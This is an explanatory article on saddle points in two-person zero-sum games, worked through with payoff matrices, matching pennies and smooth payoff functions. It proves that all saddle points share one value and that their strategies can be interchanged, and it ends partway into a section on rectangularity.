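# Saddle points in antagonistic games: why there is one value and why equilibrium strategies can be swapped

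## Antagonistic games and what each player can guarantee

An antagonistic game is a two-player game in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. English-language books more often call it a two-person zero-sum game. Chess is an example if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. So is any card game in which two people play for each other's money. The theory centers on the saddle point, a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

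An antagonistic game can have no saddle point, exactly one, or many. When there are many, they all give the same payoff, and if each player independently picks a saddle point and plays their own strategy from it, the two strategies still form a saddle point. Equilibria of other games often lack these properties. Both properties follow from comparing the largest win Player 1 can guarantee with the lowest limit Player 2 can guarantee on their own losses.

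### One payoff function for two players

Player 1 chooses a strategy x from a set X, and Player 2 chooses a strategy y from a set Y. Neither sees the other's choice. Player 2 then pays Player 1 the amount K(x,y), or Player 1 pays Player 2 if that amount is negative. One payoff function, K, is enough for both players because Player 2's payoff is always −K(x,y). Player 1 wants K(x,y) to be large and Player 2 wants it to be small, so the triple (X, Y, K) describes the whole game.

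The payoffs only have to add up to a constant, which need not be zero. If two firms compete for shares of a market of fixed size, their shares always add up to 100 per cent, and subtracting 50 from each share gives a zero-sum game without changing what either firm prefers. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Two-person zero-sum game*, the game theorist E. B. Yanovskaya points out that the players therefore have nothing to negotiate about, since any agreement that raised one player's payoff would lower the other's by the same amount. She counts sports matches, parlour games and some military operations among the conflicts that fit the model.

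A strategy here means a complete plan for playing the game, which may be much more than a single move. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, illustrates this with a small card game. Player 1 picks one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and Player 2 tries to guess it. After each wrong guess Player 1 announces whether the guess was too high or too low. When Player 2 finally gets it right, Player 2 pays Player 1 the number of guesses it took. Player 1 has three strategies, one for each card. Player 2 has five, once the obviously bad ones are out of the way, and each is a rule for what to guess next after every possible answer:

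| | Guess 1, then 2, then 3 | Guess 1, then 3, then 2 | Guess 2, then follow the answer | Guess 3, then 1, then 2 | Guess 3, then 2, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Card 2** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Card 3** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 now chooses a row and Player 2 chooses a column, and these two choices replace the back-and-forth of guesses and answers. Any antagonistic game with finitely many strategies on each side reduces to a table like this, the payoff matrix, so game theorists call such games matrix games.

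Some older English books call them "rectangular games" because the payoff table is a rectangle. The name is unrelated to rectangularity, the property that a game's equilibria form a product of two sets, one set of strategies for each player.

### The lower and the upper value

Here is a matrix M with three rows for Player 1 and four columns for Player 2. The margins hold the smallest entry of each row and the largest entry of each column.

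| M | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **R2** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **R3** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Column maximum** | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | |

Suppose Player 1 is considering R2, which contains the largest number in the table. If Player 2 happens to choose C1, Player 1 wins 6. But Player 2 may choose C3, and then Player 1 wins nothing. The row minimum, 0, is all that R2 guarantees. R1 and R3 each guarantee 2, and no row guarantees more. The most Player 1 can guarantee is the largest of the row minima, and this is the lower value of the game:

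lower value = max over x of (min over y of K(x,y)).

Player 2 reads the table by columns. A column maximum is the most that Player 2 can end up paying after choosing that column. C1 exposes Player 2 to a loss of 6 and C3 to a loss of 4, while C2 and C4 cap the loss at 2. The smallest of the column maxima is the upper value, the least to which Player 2 can hold the payoff:

upper value = min over y of (max over x of K(x,y)).

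In M, the lower and upper values are both 2. When these values are equal, that number is the value of the game, so M has value 2. A strategy is optimal if it guarantees its player the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In M, R1 and R3 are optimal for Player 1, and C2 and C4 for Player 2.

In an antagonistic game, Player 2 wants the outcome that is worst for Player 1. For this reason, the Russian textbook chapter *Антагонистические игры. Седловые точки* ("Antagonistic games. Saddle points") calls seeking a guaranteed payoff especially appropriate in these games. Planning for the worst case is often too pessimistic when the "opponent" is the weather, which has no interest in the outcome. Statisticians sometimes do treat a decision under uncertainty as a game against nature, but as Yanovskaya notes, this requires the extra assumption that the unknown facts will turn out as badly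 as possible for the decision maker.

A guaranteed payoff can be negative. A lower value of −3, for example, means that Player 1 can be sure of losing no more than 3.

If the strategy sets are infinite, the best guarantee may be a bound that a player can approach but not reach. The definitions then need a supremum (least upper bound) and an infimum (greatest lower bound) instead of the maximum and minimum, and a player can secure the lower or upper value only to within any chosen ε > 0.

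### Why the lower value is never above the upper value

Take any strategy x for Player 1 and any strategy y for Player 2. Then

min over y′ of K(x,y′) ≤ K(x,y) ≤ max over x′ of K(x′,y).

The left end depends only on x and the right end only on y, so the largest left end (the lower value) is at most the smallest right end (the upper value).

This proof assumes nothing about the sets X and Y or the function K. (For infinite sets, supremum and infimum replace max and min.) If, for example, Player 1 could guarantee at least 3 and Player 2 could hold the payoff to at most 2, both could carry out their plans in the same play, and the payoff would be at least 3 and at most 2, which is impossible.

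The two values are also the payoffs when one player must choose first and the other sees that choice before replying. If Player 1 chooses first, Player 2 will answer each row with its smallest entry, so Player 1 does best to pick the row with the largest minimum, and the payoff is the lower value. If Player 2 chooses first, the payoff is the upper value. Because the lower value never exceeds the upper value, choosing first is never an advantage in an antagonistic game. In M it is no disadvantage either, since Player 1 could announce R1 in advance and still win 2.

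### Matching pennies and the use of chance

In other games the order matters greatly. In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. In the version Yanovskaya uses, Player 1 loses 1 if the coins match and wins 1 if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Column maximum** | 1 | 1 | |

The lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1. Whoever has to show their coin first loses. When the players choose simultaneously, the two guarantees show only that the payoff lies between −1 and 1, which was already clear. The Russian chapter concludes more generally that when a game has no value, much depends on what each player knows about the other's choice.

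The lower and upper values can differ even when the payoff function is smooth. In an example from the same chapter, both players choose a number between 0 and 1, and Player 2 loses the squared distance, K(x,y) = (x − y)², to Player 1. If Player 1 goes first, Player 2 copies the number and loses nothing, so the lower value is 0. If Player 2 goes first, the safest number is ½, and Player 1 replies with 0 or 1 and wins ¼, which is the upper value. But with K(x,y) = x − y on the same interval, both values are 0, because Player 1 does best with x = 1 and Player 2 with y = 1 no matter what the other does.

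In matching pennies, both players can improve their guarantees by choosing at random. Suppose Player 1 shows heads with probability p and tails with probability 1 − p. Player 1's average payoff is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against heads and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against tails. These are negatives of each other, so one of them is below zero unless p = ½, when both are zero. Player 1 can therefore guarantee an average of 0 by tossing the coin fairly. The same calculation shows that Player 2 can hold the average to 0 with a fair toss, so the two guarantees, which were −1 and 1 without randomization, are now equal.

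A probability distribution over a player's original choices is a mixed strategy, and the original choices are pure strategies. In a matrix game with entries aᵢⱼ, if Player 1 uses row i with probability xᵢ and Player 2 uses column j with probability yⱼ, the payoff function becomes the expected payoff

K(x,y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ,

where x and y now stand for whole lists of probabilities. The definitions of lower value, upper value and saddle point carry over word for word. The meaning of "guarantee" has weakened a little, though. In a single round of matching pennies Player 1 still wins 1 or loses 1, and the guaranteed 0 is only an average. So the theory of mixed strategies applies to players who are willing to judge a gamble by its expected payoff.

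John von Neumann proved that mixed strategies close the gap between the lower and upper values in every matrix game. In Raghavan's card game, the lower value in pure strategies is 1 and the upper value is 2. Player 1 can guarantee an average of at least 9/5 against each of the five guessing plans by picking cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Player 2 can hold the average to 9/5 by guessing 2 first with probability 3/5 and using "1, then 3, then 2" and "3, then 1, then 2" with probability 1/5 each, so the value of the game is 9/5.

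### Saddle points as Nash equilibria

Guarantees concern one player's strategy against everything the opponent might do. A saddle point is a condition on a pair of strategies. The pair (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point of K if, for all x and y,

K(x,y\*) ≤ K(x\*,y\*) ≤ K(x\*,y).

The left inequality means that Player 1 cannot raise the payoff by leaving x\* while Player 2 stays at y\*. The right one means that Player 2 cannot lower it by leaving y\* while Player 1 stays at x\*. In M, the pair (R1, C2) satisfies both inequalities. Every entry in column C2 is 2, so Player 1 gains nothing by switching rows, and no entry in row R1 is below 2, so Player 2 gains nothing by switching columns. In matching pennies, no pair of pure strategies satisfies both, because the losing player would always have won by turning the coin over.

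A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy gives that player the highest payoff available while the others keep theirs fixed. Game theorists use it for games outside the antagonistic class, most of which have a separate payoff function for each player and some of which have more than two players. In an antagonistic game, the equilibrium condition for Player 1 is K(x,y\*) ≤ K(x\*,y\*) for every x. Player 2's payoff is −K, so the condition for Player 2 is −K(x\*,y) ≤ −K(x\*,y\*) for every y, which is equivalent to K(x\*,y\*) ≤ K(x\*,y). These are the two saddle-point inequalities, so the saddle points of an antagonistic game are exactly its Nash equilibria.

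### History and names

People solved particular games of this kind long before there was a theory. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Games, theory of* credits Waldegrave with finding optimal mixed strategies for the card game Le Her in 1712. Émile Borel later studied matrix games systematically and proved that optimal mixed strategies exist in certain cases, but according to Raghavan he suspected that some games have no value even with mixing. In 1928, von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games") that every matrix game has a value in mixed strategies. The result attracted little notice until von Neumann and Morgenstern built a general theory around it and presented it to economists in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They also introduced the term "strictly determined", and called a game with a saddle point in pure strategies, like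 M, "specially strictly determined" (ProofWiki, *Definition:Specially Strictly Determined Game*). John Nash extended the idea of equilibrium to games with any number of players and any mixture of interests. His short note *Equilibrium points in n person games* points out that any two equilibrium points of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expectations, and that this can fail in general. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he called a game "solvable" only if strategies can be swapped between its equilibria, and observed that two-person zero-sum games always meet this condition. Meanwhile, Russian authors were writing about the same games under the name "antagonistic". N. N. Vorob'ev used it in his survey *The present state of the theory of games* (1970), and the translator of his later textbook chapter, *Two-person zero-sum games* (1994), added a note that this is the usual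 Russian term.

Russian authors also use two different words for the value of a game, which can confuse readers who move between languages. Some call it *цена*, literally "price", and others *значение*, "value". Yanovskaya explains in *Бесконечные антагонистические игры* ("Infinite antagonistic games") that both words translate the English "value" and that the Soviet abstracting journal for mathematics settled on *значение*.

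## How a saddle point is recognised

The condition for a saddle point (x\*, y\*) is that, for every x in X and every y in Y,

K(x,y\*) ≤ K(x\*,y\*) ≤ K(x\*,y).

The left half makes x\* a best reply to y\*, and the right half makes y\* a best reply to x\*. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle point in game theory* combines the two halves in one equation:

K(x\*,y\*) = max over x of K(x,y\*) = min over y of K(x\*,y).

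Both inequalities allow ties, so a player at a saddle point may have other strategies that do just as well, as long as none does better. The condition covers only changes of strategy by one player at a time. In the matrix M, a joint change from (R1,C2) to (R2,C1) would raise the payoff from 2 to 6, but neither player can make that change alone, so it doesn't affect whether (R1,C2) is a saddle point.

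### The test for a matrix

In a matrix, Player 1 chooses the row, so changing only Player 1's strategy moves to another entry in the same column. The left half of the condition therefore holds when the entry is the largest in its column. Player 2 chooses the column, so the right half holds when the entry is the smallest in its row. An entry is a saddle point exactly when it passes both tests.

Here is M again, with an "r" beside every entry that is smallest in its row and a "c" beside every entry that is largest in its column.

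| M | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 5 | 2 (r, c) | 3 | 2 (r, c) |
| **R2** | 6 (c) | 2 (c) | 0 (r) | 1 |
| **R3** | 3 | 2 (r, c) | 4 (c) | 2 (r, c) |

Four entries carry both letters, so M has four saddle points: (R1,C2), (R1,C4), (R3,C2) and (R3,C4).

The table has a fifth 2, at (R2,C2), but it is not a saddle point. It is the largest entry in its column, tied with the other two, so Player 1 has no reason to leave R2 while Player 2 stays at C2. But row R2 also contains a 1 and a 0, so Player 2 would switch to C3, where the payoff is 0. A pair of strategies can therefore have a payoff equal to the value of the game without being a saddle point.

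In Raghavan's card game, every row of the payoff matrix has minimum 1, while the column maxima are all 2 or 3. No entry is both a row minimum and a column maximum, so the game has no saddle point in pure strategies.

The test is easy to apply the wrong way round, because many authors in optimization and machine learning give the first variable to the player who minimizes the payoff. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) follows this convention. If the row player minimizes, a saddle point is the largest entry in its row and the smallest in its column. No entry of M passes that version of the test.

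To check whether an entry of M is a saddle point, we need only the six entries in its row and column, out of twelve in the matrix. If it is a saddle point, those six entries also determine the value of the game. For example, the entry at (R1,C2) is 2. Column C2 contains nothing above 2, so every row has an entry of at most 2, and Player 1 has no row that guarantees more than 2. Row R1 contains nothing below 2, so every column has an entry of at least 2, and Player 2 has no column that guarantees a payoff below 2. The value of the game must therefore be 2, whatever the other six entries are.

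### Saddle points and optimal strategies

The same reasoning works for any antagonistic game, and it also runs backwards, from guarantees to saddle points. Write g(x) for the payoff that strategy x guarantees Player 1, and h(y) for the cap that strategy y puts on the payoff:

g(x) = inf over y of K(x,y), and h(y) = sup over x of K(x,y).

The lower value is the supremum of g, the upper value is the infimum of h, and g(x) ≤ K(x,y) ≤ h(y) for every pair of strategies. Player 1 *attains* the lower value if some strategy x\* guarantees a payoff of at least that value, and Player 2 attains the upper value if some strategy y\* keeps the payoff to at most that value.

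**Theorem.** A game has a saddle point exactly when its lower and upper values are equal and both players attain them. The saddle points are then exactly the pairs (x\*, y\*) in which x\* is optimal for Player 1 and y\* is optimal for Player 2.

*From a saddle point to equal values.* Suppose (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point. By the right half of the condition, K(x\*,y) is never below K(x\*,y\*), so g(x\*) = K(x\*,y\*). By the left half, K(x,y\*) is never above K(x\*,y\*), so h(y\*) = K(x\*,y\*). Hence

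lower value ≥ g(x\*) = K(x\*,y\*) = h(y\*) ≥ upper value.

The lower value can never exceed the upper value, so all five quantities are equal. The game has a value, K(x\*,y\*). Player 1 attains it with x\* and Player 2 with y\*, so both strategies are optimal.

*From equal values to a saddle point.* Now suppose the lower and upper values are both v. Because both players attain v, we can choose a strategy x\* with g(x\*) = v and a strategy y\* with h(y\*) = v. This is the step that uses attainment. Then

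v = g(x\*) ≤ K(x\*,y\*) ≤ h(y\*) = v,

so K(x\*,y\*) = v. For any x, K(x,y\*) ≤ h(y\*) = v, which is the left half of the saddle-point condition. For any y, K(x\*,y) ≥ g(x\*) = v, which is the right half. So (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point. We chose x\* and y\* separately and used nothing about them except that each is optimal, so every pair of optimal strategies is a saddle point. ∎

The proof requires the outer maximum and minimum to exist, but Player 2 need not have a best reply to every x, nor Player 1 to every y. KFUPM's lecture notes *Duality by the Minimax Theorem* make this explicit by writing the hypothesis as "max inf = min sup". Under this hypothesis, y\* is a best reply to x\*, and x\* to y\*.

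A matrix game with pure strategies has finitely many rows and columns, so some row attains the largest minimum and some column attains the smallest maximum. A saddle point therefore exists exactly when the lower and upper values are equal. Bogomolny proves this in *Minimax Principle* by considering the entry where that row and column cross. This entry lies between the lower and upper values, so if they are equal, it equals both. When the strategy sets are infinite, the two values can be equal even though one player can only approach the common value without attaining it, and then there is no saddle point.

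Attainment without equality is not enough either. In matching pennies, both players attain their values, −1 and 1, with either side of the coin, and there is no saddle point. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a smooth payoff function. After exchanging its letters so that Player 2 minimizes over y, it is

K(x,y) = y⁴/4 − y²/2 + xy,

where both players may choose any real number. If Player 2 picks any y other than 0, Player 1 can make xy as large as they like, so only y = 0 caps the payoff, and it caps it at 0. If Player 1 picks x = 0, the lowest payoff is −¼, which Player 2 reaches with y = 1 or y = −1. Any other x is worse for Player 1, because Player 2 can then choose whichever of 1 and −1 makes xy negative and push the payoff below −¼. The lower value is −¼ and the upper value is 0. Both players attain them, but the gap remains.

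The theorem splits the search for a saddle point into two separate problems, maximizing g for Player 1 and minimizing h for Player 2. Kılınç-Karzan and Nemirovski (2025) call these the primal and dual problems of the antagonistic game in *Saddle Points*, a chapter of an optimization textbook, and characterize saddle points by the solutions and optimal values of the two problems. In M, the solutions are R1 and R3 for Player 1 and C2 and C4 for Player 2. Each solution for Player 1 forms a saddle point with each solution for Player 2, which gives the four saddle points found earlier and explains why the strategies of two saddle points can be swapped.

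The textbook chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* concludes from this that, if a saddle point exists, a player can find their part of one without consulting the opponent, by choosing any strategy with the best guarantee. Every finite game has such strategies, even one without a saddle point, so finding one does not show that a saddle point exists.

A proposed saddle point is often easier to confirm than to find. KFUPM shows that (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point if there is a number α such that x\* guarantees Player 1 at least α and y\* holds the payoff to at most α. The payoff at (x\*, y\*) must then equal α, so the two guarantees become the two halves of the saddle-point condition. This test does not require working out the lower and upper values first, which helps when the payoffs come from a formula rather than a table.

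### Two payoff functions on a square

Let the players choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and let K(x,y) = x² − y². The partial derivatives, 2x and −2y, are both zero at (0,0). From there, the surface rises in the x-direction and falls in the y-direction, like a riding saddle.

In calculus, (0,0) is a saddle point of x² − y². The usual test, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives in its comments on the game-theoretic definition, uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A point where all first derivatives are zero is a saddle point if the Hessian there is non-singular and has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Here the eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

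But (0,0) is not an equilibrium of the game, because 0 is each player's worst possible reply to the other's 0. Player 1 wants a large payoff and controls x, the direction in which the surface rises, so Player 1 can raise the payoff from 0 to 1 by moving to 1 or −1. Player 2 controls the direction in which the surface falls, and can lower the payoff to −1 in the same way.

The saddle points of the game are the four corners, (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1), each with payoff 0. If Player 1 chooses 1 or −1, the payoff is 1 − y², which is at least 0. If Player 2 chooses 1 or −1, it is x² − 1, which is at most 0. By the shortcut with α = 0, every corner is therefore a saddle point. There are no others, because any other x guarantees only x² − 1, which is negative, and any other y caps the payoff only at 1 − y², which is positive. The center is not an equilibrium even though its payoff is also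 0, just as (R2,C2) was not one in M despite its payoff of 2.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use the same function, x² − y², to illustrate an equilibrium at (0,0). There is no contradiction, because they assign the players to the axes differently, with the x-player minimizing and the y-player maximizing.

Now let K(x,y) = xy on the same square. The partial derivatives, y and x, again both vanish only at (0,0), and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so calculus also classifies this point as a saddle. This time the point is an equilibrium, because if either player chooses 0, the payoff is 0 whatever the other does. It is the only equilibrium, because any other choice guarantees a player less. An x other than 0 guarantees Player 1 only −|x|, since Player 2 can reply with 1 or −1, and a y other than 0 caps the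 payoff only at |y|. The lower and upper values are therefore both 0, and each player's only optimal strategy is 0.

The pair (½, 0) shows why both halves of the condition must hold. Every x is a best reply to y = 0, including x = ½. But y = 0 is not a best reply to x = ½, because Player 2 can lower the payoff to −½ by choosing y = −1.

The two functions have nearly the same graph. If u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, then

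xy = ½(u² − v²),

so the surface xy is the surface x² − y² at half the height, turned by 45°. It rises along one diagonal of the square and falls along the other, and is level along both axes. A player acting alone can move only parallel to an axis, so from the center neither player can reach the higher or the lower ground. If we turn x² − y² by 90° instead, we get y² − x². Its center is an equilibrium at which each player would actually lose by moving, since Player 1 would lower the payoff and Player 2 would raise it.

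Yu (2021) warns students about the two meanings in the lecture notes *Minimax*: "This saddle point is not that saddle point!" In calculus, a saddle point depends only on the shape of the surface nearby, and it does not matter who controls which variable. In a game, each player compares a strategy with all their others, not only nearby ones, while the opponent's stays fixed. The name fits a game like y² − x² well, but it fits the corner (1,1) of the first example less well, because the surface there is an ordinary slope that rises as x grows and falls as y grows. Both players would like to go further in their own direction and stop only because they have reached the edge of the square.

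### What derivatives can settle

These examples show that vanishing derivatives are neither sufficient nor necessary for a saddle point of a game. For x² − y², the derivatives are zero at the center, which is not an equilibrium, and they are 2 and −2 at the corner (1,1), which is an equilibrium.

They are necessary at an interior point, where each player has room to move both ways. If x\* is a best reply to y\*, then x\* maximizes K(x,y\*), a function of x alone, and at an interior maximum the slope must be zero. The same argument applies to y\*, which minimizes K(x\*,y). At an endpoint, the slope may be different from zero as long as the only profitable direction leads out of the interval. For intervals, both cases fit into one pair of inequalities, which must hold for every x in X and every y in Y:

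∂K/∂x · (x − x\*) ≤ 0 and ∂K/∂y · (y − y\*) ≥ 0,

with both derivatives taken at (x\*, y\*). If the first failed for some x, Player 1 could raise the payoff by taking a small step from x\* toward x. At the corner (1,1), the inequalities become 2(x − 1) ≤ 0 and −2(y − 1) ≥ 0, and both hold throughout the square. Unfortunately they also hold at the center, where both products are zero.

Second derivatives rule out more candidates. When Player 1 maximizes K over x and Player 2 minimizes it over y, an interior equilibrium must satisfy ∂²K/∂x² ≤ 0 and ∂²K/∂y² ≥ 0. Jin and colleagues give this condition with the players' roles reversed. For K = x² − y², the center fails both inequalities because the second derivatives are 2 and −2.

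Their example sin(x + y), in which the players may choose any real numbers, fails the condition everywhere. Its two second derivatives are always equal, and where the first derivatives vanish, the second derivatives are both 1 or both −1, so the condition holds for one player and fails for the other. The same conclusion follows without calculus. A player who knows the other's number can set the sum x + y to any value, so at every pair of choices at least one player would want to change. The lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1, as in matching pennies.

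Even strict versions of the second-derivative condition show only that neither player gains by a *small* change. Take K(x,y) = 2x⁴ − x² + y² on the square from −1 to 1. At (0,0), the first derivatives are zero and the second derivatives are −2 and 2, as the strict condition requires. Player 1 would lose by moving slightly from 0, but moving to 1 would raise the payoff from 0 to 1, so (0,0) is not a saddle point of the game.

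Concavity in x and convexity in y rule out such distant gains. A differentiable function of one variable is concave if its graph never lies above any of its tangent lines, and convex if it never lies below any of them. If K is concave in x for each fixed y, then for every x

K(x,y\*) ≤ K(x\*,y\*) + ∂K/∂x · (x − x\*),

with the derivative taken at (x\*, y\*). When the derivative is zero, the last term disappears and what remains is the left half of the saddle-point condition. Convexity in y gives the right half in the same way. So for a payoff function that is concave in x and convex in y, an interior point is a saddle point of the game exactly when both derivatives vanish, as Zhang and colleagues state in their own convention. The pair of inequalities that covered endpoints also becomes sufficient, because the last term is then at most zero for Player 1, and the matching term for Player 2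 is at least zero. KFUPM proves this for convex strategy sets in general, with scalar products in place of ordinary multiplication when a strategy consists of several numbers.

The function xy is linear in each variable separately, so it is both concave and convex in each, and the vanishing derivatives at (0,0) prove that the point is an equilibrium. The test does not apply to x² − y², because this function is convex in x and concave in y, the opposite of what the test requires for each player. For K(x,y) = x − y, with x and y between 0 and 1, the derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere, so they never vanish. This function is also linear in each variable, and (1,1) is a saddle point because the inequalities hold there.

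The squared distance K(x,y) = (x − y)² on the same interval is convex in y, as required, but it is also convex in x rather than concave. Its derivatives with respect to x and y are 2(x − y) and −2(x − y), which are both zero wherever x = y. None of these points is an equilibrium. Player 2 cannot do better at them, since 0 is the lowest possible payoff, but Player 1 gains by moving away. The game has no saddle point at all, because its lower and upper values differ.

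## Why all saddle points share one value and their strategies can be swapped

The four saddle points of M all have payoff 2, and the four saddle points of x² − y² on the square all have payoff 0. The online textbook section *Equilibrium Points*, from Runestone Academy, asks students to look for an exception. Suppose we want a 2 × 2 matrix with one saddle point of payoff 1 and another of payoff 2.

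The two entries can't share a row, because Player 2 would leave the 2 for the 1. They can't share a column either, because Player 1 would leave the 1 for the 2. That leaves the diagonal:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | a |
| **Bottom** | b | 2 |

The entry a must be at least 1, or Player 2 would leave the top left corner for it, and at most 2, or Player 1 would leave the bottom right corner for it, so 1.5 would work. But b must be at most 1 to keep Player 1 in the top left corner, and at least 2 to keep Player 2 in the bottom right corner. No number satisfies both conditions, so no such matrix exists.

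### A chain of four inequalities

The same squeeze works in every antagonistic game, and it also proves that the strategies can be swapped.

**Theorem.** If (x₁,y₁) and (x₂,y₂) are saddle points of K, then (x₁,y₂) and (x₂,y₁) are saddle points too, and all four pairs have the same payoff.

*The payoffs are equal.* Start at (x₁,y₁) and change one player's strategy at a time until we are back where we began:

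K(x₁,y₁) ≤ K(x₁,y₂) ≤ K(x₂,y₂) ≤ K(x₂,y₁) ≤ K(x₁,y₁).

Each inequality is one half of a saddle-point condition:

1. K(x₁,y₁) ≤ K(x₁,y₂), because Player 2 cannot lower the payoff by leaving (x₁,y₁) for y₂.
2. K(x₁,y₂) ≤ K(x₂,y₂), because Player 1 cannot raise the payoff by leaving (x₂,y₂) for x₁.
3. K(x₂,y₂) ≤ K(x₂,y₁), because Player 2 cannot lower the payoff by leaving (x₂,y₂) for y₁.
4. K(x₂,y₁) ≤ K(x₁,y₁), because Player 1 cannot raise the payoff by leaving (x₁,y₁) for x₂.

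The payoff never falls along the chain and ends at the value it started from, so all four payoffs are equal.

*The swapped pairs are saddle points.* Equal payoffs are not enough for this, since (R2,C2) in M has the same payoff as the saddle points and is not one of them. We still have to compare (x₁,y₂) with every strategy either player might switch to. For any x and any y,

K(x,y₂) ≤ K(x₂,y₂) = K(x₁,y₂) = K(x₁,y₁) ≤ K(x₁,y).

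The first inequality holds because (x₂,y₂) is a saddle point, the last because (x₁,y₁) is one, and the equalities come from the chain. Reading only the ends and the middle gives K(x,y₂) ≤ K(x₁,y₂) ≤ K(x₁,y), which is the saddle-point condition for (x₁,y₂). Exchanging the subscripts 1 and 2 gives the condition for (x₂,y₁). ∎

In the failed 2 × 2 matrix, the first two steps of the chain require 1 ≤ a ≤ 2, which is possible, but the last two require 2 ≤ b ≤ 1, which no number b satisfies.

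### What the proof needs and what it can do without

The proof depends on the players' interests being exactly opposed. Steps 1 and 3 use the equilibrium conditions for Player 2, whose payoff is −K. A move that doesn't raise −K doesn't lower K, so both players' conditions are inequalities in K, and all four can be chained together.

If the players' interests are not opposed, the first step of the chain can fail. Suppose Player 1 chooses x and Player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and each player receives −(x − y)², so both want to match. Both (0,0) and (1,1) are Nash equilibria. At (0,0), Player 2 won't switch to 1, because that would lower Player 2's payoff from 0 to −1. But the switch would lower Player 1's payoff by the same amount, so the inequality needed for step 1 is false. The swapped pair (0,1) is not an equilibrium, even though the payoffs at (0,0) and (1,1) are equal.

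The proof uses nothing else about the game. The strategy sets may be finite or infinite, and they need no notion of distance or averaging. K need not be continuous, concave or convex. The payoffs may be infinite, because the proof compares them but never adds or subtracts them.

This generality is useful in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (Murhekar and Sharma, 2023), which studies games that last until both players pick the same number. One of them is hand cricket, which children play in India. In each round a batter and a bowler both show a number, say from 1 to 6, and the batter scores her number. When the numbers match, the batter is out and the game ends. The batter wants a large total and the bowler wants a small one. A strategy may depend on all previous rounds, so each player has uncountably many strategies. The total can also be infinite if the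 numbers never match.

One equilibrium is easy to check if we also count the batter's score in the last round. The batter shows each number with probability 1/6, and the bowler shows the number i with probability i/21. Against this bowler, a batter who shows i scores i and is out with probability i/21, so her expected score in every round is 21 times her chance of getting out. She is sure to get out eventually, so her expected total is 21 whatever she does. Against this batter, the bowler has a 1/6 chance of a match in every round, whatever number he shows. The game therefore lasts six rounds on average, at 3.5 points a round, and the expected total is again 21. By the theorem, every other equilibrium also has an expected total of 21, including any whose strategies depend on earlier rounds. Murhekar and Sharma use a theorem about eigenvectors of matrices to prove that equilibria exist in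 a whole class of such games, but they use the chain to prove that the equilibria of a zero-sum game share one payoff.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a saddle point exists. Matching pennies has none in pure strategies, so the theorem holds there only because there is nothing to compare. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees a saddle point in mixed strategies, and writers often derive the single payoff from it. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, lists the single payoff among the consequences of von Neumann's theorem and of the fact that equilibria are the pairs of optimal strategies. That derivation is correct, but it needs von Neumann's theorem only to show that the game has an equilibrium.

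### A second proof, from optimal strategies

We already know that in a game with a saddle point, the saddle points are exactly the pairs (x\*, y\*) in which x\* is optimal for Player 1 and y\* is optimal for Player 2. Every saddle point therefore has payoff v, the value of the game, because x\* guarantees Player 1 at least v and y\* limits the payoff to at most v. If (x₁,y₁) and (x₂,y₂) are saddle points, then x₁ and y₂ are both optimal, so (x₁,y₂) is also a saddle point.

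In *Zero Sum Games*, Rubinstein (2005) teaches this result as a link between individual decision-making and the reasoning behind Nash equilibrium. He calls a strategy with the best guarantee a "maxminimizer" and gives two reasons a player might look for one. The player may simply be cautious and prepare for the worst, or may reason strategically and expect the opponent to reply as well as possible, even though the two choose simultaneously. In an antagonistic game, both reasons lead to the same strategies.

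The chain is the more elementary of the two proofs. It uses no guarantees, no lower or upper value and no earlier theorem. If someone claims to have found two saddle points with different payoffs, checking its four steps will reveal a player who would gain by changing strategy. But the chain proves only that the payoffs are equal, while the proof from optimal strategies also shows that they equal the value of the game. The second proof also covers optimal strategies that the players found separately, without knowing any saddle point.

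Knowing what the common payoff is also lets us compare one game with another, which the chain doesn't let us do. Rubinstein sets two such comparisons as exercises. If we raise some of the payoffs to Player 1, no row minimum falls, so the lower value doesn't fall and any saddle point of the new game gives Player 1 at least as much as before. If we forbid Player 1 one of the rows, the lower value can't rise, so no saddle point of the reduced game gives Player 1 more. In M, forbidding R1 leaves the payoff at 2, because R3 also guarantees 2. If we forbid both, only R2 remains and the payoff drops to 0.

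### The equilibria form a rectangle

Let S be the set of equilibria of a two-player game. Let A be the set of Player 1's strategies that appear in at least one equilibrium, and let B be the corresponding set for Player 2. Each equilibrium combines a strategy from A with one from B, so S lies inside the product A × B. Rectangularity means that S equals A × B.

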